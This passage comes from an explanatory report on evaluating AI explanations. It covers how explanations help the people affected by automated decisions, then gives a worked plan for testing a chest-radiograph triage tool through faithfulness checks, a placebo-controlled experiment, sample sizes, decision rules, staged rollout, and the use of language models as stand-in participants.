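Neither study shows what patients do with an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues found that studies of explained AI for medical images have not measured its effects on patients. A hospital could start by asking the patient to repeat in his own words what he has been told, as doctors already do. In the biopsy case, the patient should be able to state why the doctor recommends the procedure, what part the network played, and what would happen if he declined. Evaluators could compare patients whose radiologist had a heat map with patients whose radiologist saw only the network's output. Both groups should receive the same consultation time, since any difference might otherwise be due to the extra minutes.

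### Who benefits from an explanation

An explanation can help people on average while widening the gap between groups. Suppose a lender sends a two-page explanation, and the share of wrongly refused applicants who find the error rises from 20 to 60 percent among graduates and from 20 to 25 percent among everyone else. If the groups are equally large, the overall rate more than doubles, to 42.5 percent, but most of the benefit goes to the graduates, who are used to dealing with such letters. Applicants who read the language poorly or use a screen reader may gain nothing.

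Even someone who finds an error may not pursue it. From a purely financial point of view, an appeal is worthwhile if

p × v > c

where p is how much the appeal raises her chance of a correct decision, v is what that decision is worth to her, and c is the cost of appealing. Suppose the loan is worth €500 to her, and an appeal would cost her €120 in lost wages. With a 20 percent chance of success, the appeal is worth €100 and she would do better to drop it. If the explanation reveals a clear error and raises her chance to 80 percent, the appeal is worth €400. But someone who would have to pay €450 for childcare and an adviser should still not appeal. An explanation can raise p, but it does nothing to reduce c.

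Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2016, the government used an automated calculation to claim that welfare recipients owed it money, and expected them to disprove the claim, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Many people paid, but in 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. An evaluator who took payment without appeal as evidence that the decisions were correct would have been badly wrong.

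Cost is one reason to let organisations challenge systems on behalf of many people. Maxwell and Bertrand cite a 2017 case that a teachers' union in Houston brought over an algorithm that scored teachers' performance. The issue was whether teachers could reproduce their scores to check them for errors. Few teachers could have afforded the lawsuit alone. An explanation that an expert can verify may also protect teachers better than one they can read themselves.

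Discrimination is especially hard to see from a single case. When several explanations of a refusal are true, a bank can give a woman one that does not mention her sex. Often no true explanation would mention it, because the model uses other data that differ between men and women. Suppose a bank refuses 40 percent of women and 25 percent of men, and every refusal letter gives a short employment history as the reason. Each letter may be true, but a woman cannot tell from hers that the bank refuses women more often.

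The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that outcome data are enough to identify such biases without explaining the model. She is right that the bank's records would show the difference, but an auditor couldn't tell from the difference alone what caused it or whether it is lawful. An explanation of the model could direct the auditor to employment history. She would then want to know whether men with the same history fared better, and whether short histories predict missed payments. The woman who was refused would still need an explanation of her own case to find out whether employment history was the reason.

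Affected people may also benefit from explanations that they never see. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations about fairness on 48 people who made parole decisions with an AI. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9 percent of the time without these explanations and 56.6 percent with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and agreement was counted whether or not the AI was right. If decisions did become fairer, as the title states, participants probably changed which recommendations they followed more than how many. Prisoners would benefit from fairer decisions without having to appeal.

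### Measures suited to affected people

Górski notes that explanations can help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, or show them how to get a different result (recourse). An evaluator should measure these separately, along with how people feel about the way they were treated.

| Aim | Measure | Why a common substitute misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Share of people who can state the main reason and predict the decision for a slightly different case | People may rate a letter as clear when they have misread it |
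| Spotting errors | Share who identify a planted error, minus the share who report one in a correct file | The number of complaints includes mistaken ones |
| Recourse | Share who choose a change that would work, and later the share who made it and were accepted | People may like advice they can't follow |
| Deciding whether to appeal | Appeal rate after wrong decisions, minus the rate after right ones | Total appeals can fall for good or bad reasons |
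| Correction | Share of all wrong decisions that end up corrected | The success rate of appeals leaves out people who never appealed |
| Respect | Rating of treatment, reported separately for right and wrong decisions | Trust can rise even when the decision is wrong |
| Equal benefit | Each measure above, by income, education, language and disability | An average can hide a group that gains nothing |

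In the court example, the appeal measure is zero without explanations, because half of each group appeals. It is 50 percentage points with the informative explanation and −25 with the reassuring one. A perfect score of 100 is not a realistic target, because some people have good reasons to appeal a decision that turns out to be right, such as an unsettled point of law.

If 60 percent of wrongly refused people notice the error, half of those appeal, and reviewers reverse 80 percent of those refusals, the correction rate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 24 percent. A better explanation that raised the share who notice to 90 percent would bring the rate to 36 percent. A simpler appeal form that raised the share who appeal from 50 to 75 percent would do the same, with no change to the explanation. An evaluator who records each step can tell an organisation whether to try improving the explanation or the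 appeal form first.

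## A worked evaluation plan

This example plan is for a hospital that takes 400 chest radiographs a day, about 3 percent of which show something urgent, such as a collapsed lung. The hospital and its figures are imaginary, but results from named studies are real. The hospital is considering a tool that scores each radiograph for urgency using the image and the reason for the request, which staff type on a form. For an extra fee, the tool also explains its score with a heat map and a line of text, such as "Reason for request: sudden chest pain (raised the score)". The hospital wants to know whether the explanation is worth having.

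### The decision, the people and the law

The evaluation team first writes down the decision, because Beaudouin and colleagues' method starts with context. The duty radiologist looks at each new film for about 15 seconds and either reads it now or leaves it in the queue. At night an emergency doctor does this. A patient whose urgent film stays in the queue may be seriously harmed. Moving a non-urgent film forward makes the patients behind it wait longer, and a study that followed only flagged patients would miss that harm.

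Doctors, managers and patient representatives then agree how bad each mistake is. They give 20 harm points for leaving an urgent film in the queue and 1 point for moving a non-urgent film forward. With these weights, a film should move forward if the risk of an urgent finding is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. Since others might reasonably choose different weights, the team repeats the analysis with 10 and 40 points for a missed urgent film.

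The legal purposes come next. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act will require that the doctor can interpret and override the score. If doctors always accept the tool's order, the patient may have a claim under the GDPR, but a court would have to decide whether a delay of some hours affects him significantly enough. Article 86 of the AI Act did not apply in the biopsy case, but it may apply here because Annex III names systems for triaging emergency patients. The hospital's lawyers need to find out whether a tool that reorders radiographs counts as one. Until they do, the team assumes that patients may have a right to an explanation and plans to test whether they can use the explanation.

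### The most an explanation could add

The team takes several thousand old films with known outcomes and calculates the harm per 1,000 films. If nobody moved any film forward in the queue, all 30 urgent films would wait, causing 600 points of harm. An ideal reasoner with the film, the form and the score would leave 2 urgent films waiting and move 40 others forward needlessly, causing 80 points of harm. The information could therefore prevent up to 520 points of harm, so it is worth helping doctors use it.

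The team also uses the break-even formula to set the smallest gain that would justify the explanation. That gain is 20 points per 1,000 films, equivalent to reading one urgent film on time.

### A minimum test of faithfulness

Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, recommend checking that an explanation is technically sound before testing it on people. They name two properties, fidelity (here called faithfulness) and stability, which means that similar inputs get similar explanations. The hospital sets four requirements:

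- When the manufacturer replaces the network's weights with random numbers, the heat map must change.
- The manufacturer trains a copy of the network on films in which a small letter in the corner accompanies urgent findings. Where removing the letter lowers the copy's score, the map must highlight the letter in at least 90 percent of films.
- If the text claims that the reason for the request raised the score, replacing it with "routine check" must lower the score in at least 95 percent of cases.
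- If a slight change in brightness leaves the score the same, the map must highlight the same part of the lung in at least 95 percent of films.

Only the manufacturer can do the first two tests, so the hospital should make them a condition of purchase. The pass marks are also a matter of judgement. An unfaithful explanation might still help doctors on average, but this hospital also wants to use the explanations to look for faults in the tool and in letters to patients.

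### A pilot without explanations

Twelve doctors now sort old films using the score alone. They leave 5 of every 30 urgent films in the queue and move 60 others forward needlessly, for a penalty of 160 points per 1,000 films. Even a perfect explanation could only reduce the penalty to 80 points. That 80-point reduction is four times the smallest worthwhile gain, so the project continues. If the penalty had been 90 points, an explanation could have removed at most 10, and the hospital could have stopped before paying for a large experiment.

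A pilot with twelve doctors gives only a rough estimate, so the team should stop at this stage only if every value in the confidence interval leaves too little room for improvement. The pilot also measures how long decisions take and how much doctors differ, so that the team can calculate how large the main experiment needs to be.

### The main experiment

| Condition | What the doctor sees | What the comparison measures |
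|---|---|---|
| No AI | Film and form | – |
| AI-only | Film, form and score | Compared with no AI: the effect of the advice |
| Explanation | The same, plus the tool's explanation | Compared with AI-only: the whole effect of the explanation |
| Placebo | The same, plus a false explanation that looks real | Explanation compared with placebo: the effect of the explanation's content |

The placebo has to be believable, because doctors would notice a highlighted shoulder and might start to distrust the score, as may have happened with the shuffled insulin explanations. The team therefore moves the highlighted patch to another plausible part of the lungs and, in the text, names an entry on the form that did not affect the score. All the films are old, so the false explanations cannot harm a patient. The team tells the doctors about them afterwards.

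The experiment uses 240 films, 80 of them urgent. The tool's score is wrong for 48 films, of which 24 are urgent films it missed and 24 are false alarms. These are the tool's real mistakes, so the explanations are the ones doctors would see in practice. Specialists judge whether each explanation is medically correct. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a medical-imaging study, found that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong, and that explanations with many inaccuracies made people do worse when it was right. The team therefore includes correct and incorrect explanations for both right and wrong scores.

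Urgent films and AI errors are much more common in this test than in the hospital. To estimate the harm in ordinary use, the team weights each type of film by how common it is in the hospital. It also separately reports the share of AI errors that doctors catch, which would be hard to see in the average.

The participants should be the people who will use the tool, including the emergency doctors who cover nights. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* suggests that doctors who do not specialise in reading X-rays can gain from explained advice when it is right. The hospital should therefore report results for radiologists and emergency doctors separately.

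Asking doctors whether the explanation helped them is not enough. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) found in *Care to Explain?* that the type of explanation affected how well physicians read chest radiographs and how much they trusted the AI, even when they were not aware of it. According to Healthcare in Europe, the experiment had 220 participants, 132 of them radiologists, who each read eight films with a simulated AI. Recruiting this many doctors is therefore possible, at least for short sessions across several sites.

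Participants in every condition get the same tutorial, the one the hospital would give new users, because the tutorial might affect reliance as much as the explanation does. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* varied both, giving radiologists who assessed lung nodules one of two tutorials and showing them output with or without an explanation. The hospital's tutorial includes the tool's true accuracy on ordinary films and a warning that the test films are harder.

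The doctors also need a reason to weigh mistakes as the hospital does. Each doctor starts a session of 60 films with a €50 bonus, then loses €2 for every urgent film left in the queue and €0.10 for every non-urgent film moved forward. They have 15 seconds per film, with interruptions like those in the reading room.

Before the first session, the team preregisters the experiment by publishing a dated plan of what it will measure and how it will analyse the results. The main outcome is harm points per 1,000 ordinary films, compared between the explanation and AI-only conditions. The other outcomes are the share of AI errors caught, the share of correct scores followed, and time per film.

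Time matters even if accuracy does not change. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations written by a language model did not make decisions more accurate on average, but people took longer to decide and decision times varied more. People also followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. Three extra seconds per film would add 20 minutes a day at this hospital. The team records the slowest tenth of decisions as well as the average, because one film that takes two minutes holds up the whole queue.

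### How many doctors the experiment needs

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect if it exists (80 percent power), and accept a 5 percent chance of finding one when there is none (5 percent significance). If each person belongs to one group, the number needed per group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the standardised effect size. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The test is two-sided, which means that it can also detect harm. This is a real possibility, since *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance, of which 5 reported an improvement, 6 no effect and 2 a decline.

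| Effect size | Where it comes from | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Haag's average for studies at low risk of bias | 6,280 |
| 0.09 | Haag's overall average | 1,940 |
| 0.28 | Haag's average for studies at high risk of bias | 200 |
| 1.0 | Roughly the Siemens factory experiment | 16 |

Detecting an effect of 0.09 with four groups would require about 7,760 doctors. The larger estimate of 0.28 is a poor basis for planning because it comes from the least reliable studies. If the true effect were 0.09, an experiment with 200 people per group would detect it only about 15 percent of the time. A positive result would also be misleading, because with groups of that size an observed effect must be about 0.20 or more to be significant, which is more than twice the true effect.

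Suppose the explanation raises the share of correct decisions from 80 to 84 percent, and 5 percent of the variation in individual decisions comes from differences in doctors' skill. The hospital then needs fewer doctors per group if each one judges more films.

| Films per doctor | Doctors per group | Standardised size of the same 4-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,570 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 153 | 0.32 |
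| 60 | 103 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 79 | 0.45 |

More films make each doctor's score more precise, but they do not remove the differences between doctors, so the number never falls below 79. An analyst who treated 60 decisions by one doctor as if they came from 60 doctors would greatly overstate the evidence. The hospital should not simply copy an effect size from another study, because the same gain of 4 points has a standardised size of 0.10 or 0.39 depending on how many cases each person judged, as the last column shows. It is safer to plan for a gain in percentage points or harm points and take the variation from the pilot.

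The hospital can reduce the number of doctors further by having each one work in all four conditions, with 60 films in each. The team then compares each doctor with herself, so differences in skill cancel out. If the explanation helped every doctor equally on every film, about 25 doctors would be enough in total. The number rises to about 37 if the benefit varies between doctors with a standard deviation of 5 points, and to about 69 if it also varies between films with a standard deviation of 15 points. Adding doctors does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of films, so the experiment uses 240 different films rather than the same 60 four times.

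The plan therefore requires 72 doctors from several hospitals. No doctor sees a film twice, and each film appears in each condition for 18 doctors. These calculations are for the share of correct decisions. The harm score may vary more because it gives so much weight to urgent films, so the team should simulate the experiment with the pilot data and recruit more doctors if necessary.

Doctors who work in several conditions may carry over what they learn from one to the next. A doctor who discovers from the explanations that the tool often mistakes skin folds for a collapsed lung will remember this when she next sees the score alone, which would make the explanations seem less useful than they are. Haag left experiments with this design out of his meta-analysis for this reason. The team randomises the order of the conditions and separately compares the first sessions, when nobody has anything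 to carry over. With only 18 doctors per condition, this comparison can reveal only a large problem.

### Testing patients' understanding and ability to object

Patients need their own experiment because they have a different task from doctors. The team recruits adults who have recently had a hospital radiograph and gives each of them a story in which they told a nurse about sudden chest pain, then waited six hours for someone to read their radiograph. In half of the stories the nurse filled in the form correctly, and in the other half the nurse typed "routine check" by mistake, which lowered the score.

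Everyone receives a letter saying that software helped decide the order in which doctors read the films. Half the letters add an explanation, which in the faulty cases reads: "The form gave the reason as a routine check. If it had said sudden chest pain, a doctor would have read your film first." Before using a letter, the team checks this claim by changing the entry and running the tool again.

The team asks participants who made the diagnosis and what part the software played, then whether they want to object and why. Suppose 20 percent of participants object without the explanation, whether or not their form is wrong. The hospital hopes the explanation will raise this to 40 percent among people with a wrong form and leave it at 20 percent among the rest. Detecting this difference in effect with 80 percent power takes about 142 people in each of the four groups, or 568 in total. The people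 with correct forms are included to show whether the letter merely encourages complaints. Without them, 79 people in each of the two remaining groups would be enough.

Staff who normally handle complaints then receive the objections mixed with ordinary complaints, and the team counts how many objections they resolve correctly. Role play is easier to arrange than a study of real delays, and Stumpf and colleagues suggest it for job applicants. But the participants have not been frightened or hurt by a real delay, so the team should also interview some patients who have.

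### Decision rules

The team writes its decision rules into the preregistered plan so that the results can't influence them. In these rules, "gain" means the reduction in harm per 1,000 films compared with AI-only, and "interval" means the 95 percent confidence interval.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The estimated gain is at least 20 points, the interval excludes zero, and the interval for AI errors caught rules out a fall of more than 10 percentage points | Go on to a live trial |
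| The interval rules out a gain of 20 points | Drop the explanation |
| The interval includes both zero and 20 points | Do not introduce the explanation; collect more data only if the plan allowed for it |
| The explanation beats AI-only, but the interval rules out an advantage of 20 points over the placebo | Drop the explanation and test something cheaper, such as stating the tool's accuracy |
| Doctors with the score and explanation do no better than doctors without AI | Do not use that version of the tool |

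The limit of 10 percentage points for AI errors is a compromise. With 72 doctors and 48 errors, the interval would extend about 6 points on either side of the estimate. Under a stricter limit of 5 points, even an explanation that made no difference to how many errors doctors caught would usually fail. A hospital that wanted the stricter limit would need more films on which the tool is wrong.

Another rule in the plan is that saved time and doctors' satisfaction cannot make up for harm to patients. Suppose the explanation saves three seconds per film and doctors like it, but they leave one more urgent film per 1,000 in the queue. The hospital would save 20 minutes of work a day but delay about 146 urgent films a year, so under this rule it would drop or redesign the explanation.

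If doctors decide better with the heat map but patients cannot understand an explanation based on it, the hospital can keep the map for doctors and write to patients in plain words. The average may also hide a group for whom the heat map makes decisions worse, such as patients too ill to leave their beds, whose films come from portable machines. If so, the hospital turns the map off for those films until it has found the cause.

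If the hospital drops the explanation, it could still use the score alone, or it could have the AI and a doctor judge each film independently and ask another doctor to decide when they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this kind of arrangement with explained AI advice across 16 conditions from earlier experiments. The arrangement was more accurate in 11, about as accurate in 2 and less accurate in 3. Those three all came from the hotel-review task, where people's own judgements were little better than guesses, so the extra person was a poor tiebreaker. Radiologists should do much better than that, but the hospital would need a second doctor on hand to settle disagreements within minutes.

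### Introducing the tool in stages

If the explanation passes, the tool first runs for two months without showing anybody its output. The team compares the tool's scores with the final reports to check that it works on the hospital's own scanners and patients.

For the live trial, the hospital randomly assigns shifts to show either the score alone or the score with the explanation. The main outcome is the share of urgent films that doctors leave in the queue. To detect a fall in this share from 17 to 13 percent, the hospital needs about 2,500 urgent films. It takes about 12 such films a day, so the trial would last at least seven months, and longer if results vary between shifts. The team also tracks how long patients with unflagged films wait. An independent committee can stop the trial early if the explanation clearly causes harm.

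The team continues monitoring after the trial, because doctors may become less careful when the tool rarely makes mistakes. Each month it slips 20 old films on which the tool was wrong into the queue. If doctors normally catch half of these errors, chance alone can move the monthly rate by about 22 percentage points in either direction. The team therefore acts on three-month totals, which have a margin of about 13 points. If the rate falls clearly below its level in the trial, the hospital retrains the doctors or turns the explanation off. The team also repeats the faithfulness tests after every software update, since the new network may use different evidence.

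### Changes for a drone operator and a factory inspector

| | Drone operator | Factory inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Accept or reject the AI's label for a vehicle | Pass or reject a circuit board |
| People harmed by errors | Civilians and friendly forces | Customers, and workers blamed for faulty boards |
| Legal purpose | Show in a weapons review that operators can notice and stop errors | Meet machinery and product-safety rules |
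| Planted errors | Add deceptions by a mock attacker who has studied the explanations | Add effects of dust on the camera, and make errors as rare as in production in some sessions |
| Test with affected people | Replace with a test of whether investigators can reconstruct an error from the records | Ask inspectors whether they can use the records to dispute blame for an error |
| Last stage | Simulators and exercises, with no randomised trial in combat | Randomise by shift and retest a sample of boards |

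Evaluation is easiest in the factory, where staff can find out within hours whether a board works. It is hardest in the armed forces, because few qualified operators are available and the people most at risk cannot take part. In the military case, reviewers should therefore demand a larger margin of safety before they accept the explanation.

### The Dagstuhl designs

An evaluator can adapt one of the three designs in Stumpf and colleagues' report instead of starting from scratch. The designs come from a seminar of 20 researchers who wanted to make studies easier to compare. This is needed because researchers have proposed so many criteria: a review presented at the seminar had found nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI across 160 publications.

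The study design that most closely matches the hospital's tool is set in intensive care. A nurse decides which of several patients should get the only free bed, then sees the AI's ranking and decides again. One group sees the ranking alone, which provides the AI-only comparison that many studies lack. A second group sees the ranking with counterfactuals, and a third sees it with feature attributions that compare the patients. The AI is right in 80 percent of cases, and the researchers report results separately for right and wrong rankings.

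The plan has no placebo and no group that works without AI throughout, although the nurses' first decisions partly make up for that. It measures whether the nurse chose the most urgent patient and how far down the correct ranking her choice was, but not how much harm a wrong choice would do. It leaves the user to set the number of cases and participants, which is the hardest part of the planning. It also asks nurses to decide before they see the advice, which doctors using the hospital's tool would not do.

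In the second design, medical experts correct a model that classifies tumours, with and without explanations. The researchers then retrain the model and measure whether it improves. They recommend 3 mistakes among 20 images, because more might destroy the experts' trust. With so few mistakes, an expert can catch only 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent of them, and a result may depend on one unusual image. The report also leaves open whether to tell experts the model's true accuracy or a fixed figure such as 95 percent. A hospital should give the true figure, since overstating it could cause the over-reliance that the experiment is meant to measure.

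The third design, for a hiring system, is the weakest for affected people. Ideally, real applicants, job-centre staff, hiring managers and watchdogs such as unions look at different displays and fill in a questionnaire, mostly about fairness, satisfaction and trust. Stumpf and colleagues would let online participants play the applicants, but expect hiring managers to be harder to simulate. The design also measures actual understanding, but participants don't have to find an error or challenge a decision. An evaluator could add wrong files like those in the hospital's patient experiment.

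### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Doctors' time is expensive, so it would help if software could replace them in early tests. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, propose using language models that accept images and text. They adapted five earlier human studies, had 14 models act as the participants, and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

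| Task | What the models compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Say how likely you are to watch a recommended film | 6 displays | 0.76 |
| Learn a hidden rule from examples | 3 displays | 0.71 |
| Predict someone's income | 3 displays | 0.67 |
| Improve a diabetes model | 3 displays | 0.57 |
| Say whether you would follow advice on getting a loan | 200 plans | 0.51 |

The overall average was 0.65. For the loan task, the correlation shows only that models' answers, like people's, indicated less willingness to follow advice that required bigger changes.

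These figures are weak evidence that the models agree with people. Three displays have only six possible orders, and half of those give a correlation of at least 0.5, so a model that guessed at random would score that well half the time. In the income task, 9 of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5, which means that they swapped two displays that were next to each other in people's order. People had done best with similar examples, next best without AI and worst with feature attributions, so each of these models was wrong about whether one of the two explained versions was better than no AI.

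Human results also don't always clearly show which display is better. In the study of drink-driving decisions that the learning task imitates, people were right 63.6 percent of the time with counterfactuals and 61.4 percent with causal explanations, which the researchers did not consider a real difference. A model still gets credit for ranking counterfactuals higher. Across 26 comparisons, more models agreed with people when the difference between the displays was larger, so the models are least dependable for small differences like the one the hospital expects.

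A more serious limitation for the hospital is that the income task compared people without AI to people with both advice and an explanation, and had no condition with advice alone. The models' success therefore does not show that they can predict what an explanation adds to advice. Kenny and colleagues also tried a task in which participants guess someone's profession from a biography, but the models did so well without help that an explanation could make little difference. The tests also do not show that a model would respond like a tired radiologist with 15 seconds per film.

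Running the models more often does not solve this. With 100 responses, a model reproduced on average about 93 percent of the comparisons from its own full set of answers, so its answers are stable, but they can still differ from people's. A newer or larger model is not always a better stand-in. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall correlation, 0.88, while GPT-5.5 reached 0.71 and Claude 4.8 Opus 0.61.

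Kenny and colleagues want the method to complement user tests, not replace them. The hospital could use several models to compare six drafts of the explanation and find confusing wording, then show the best two or three drafts to a few doctors. It should not use the models' answers to calculate the size of the experiment, replace any of the 72 doctors, or decide whether the explanation is safe to introduce.
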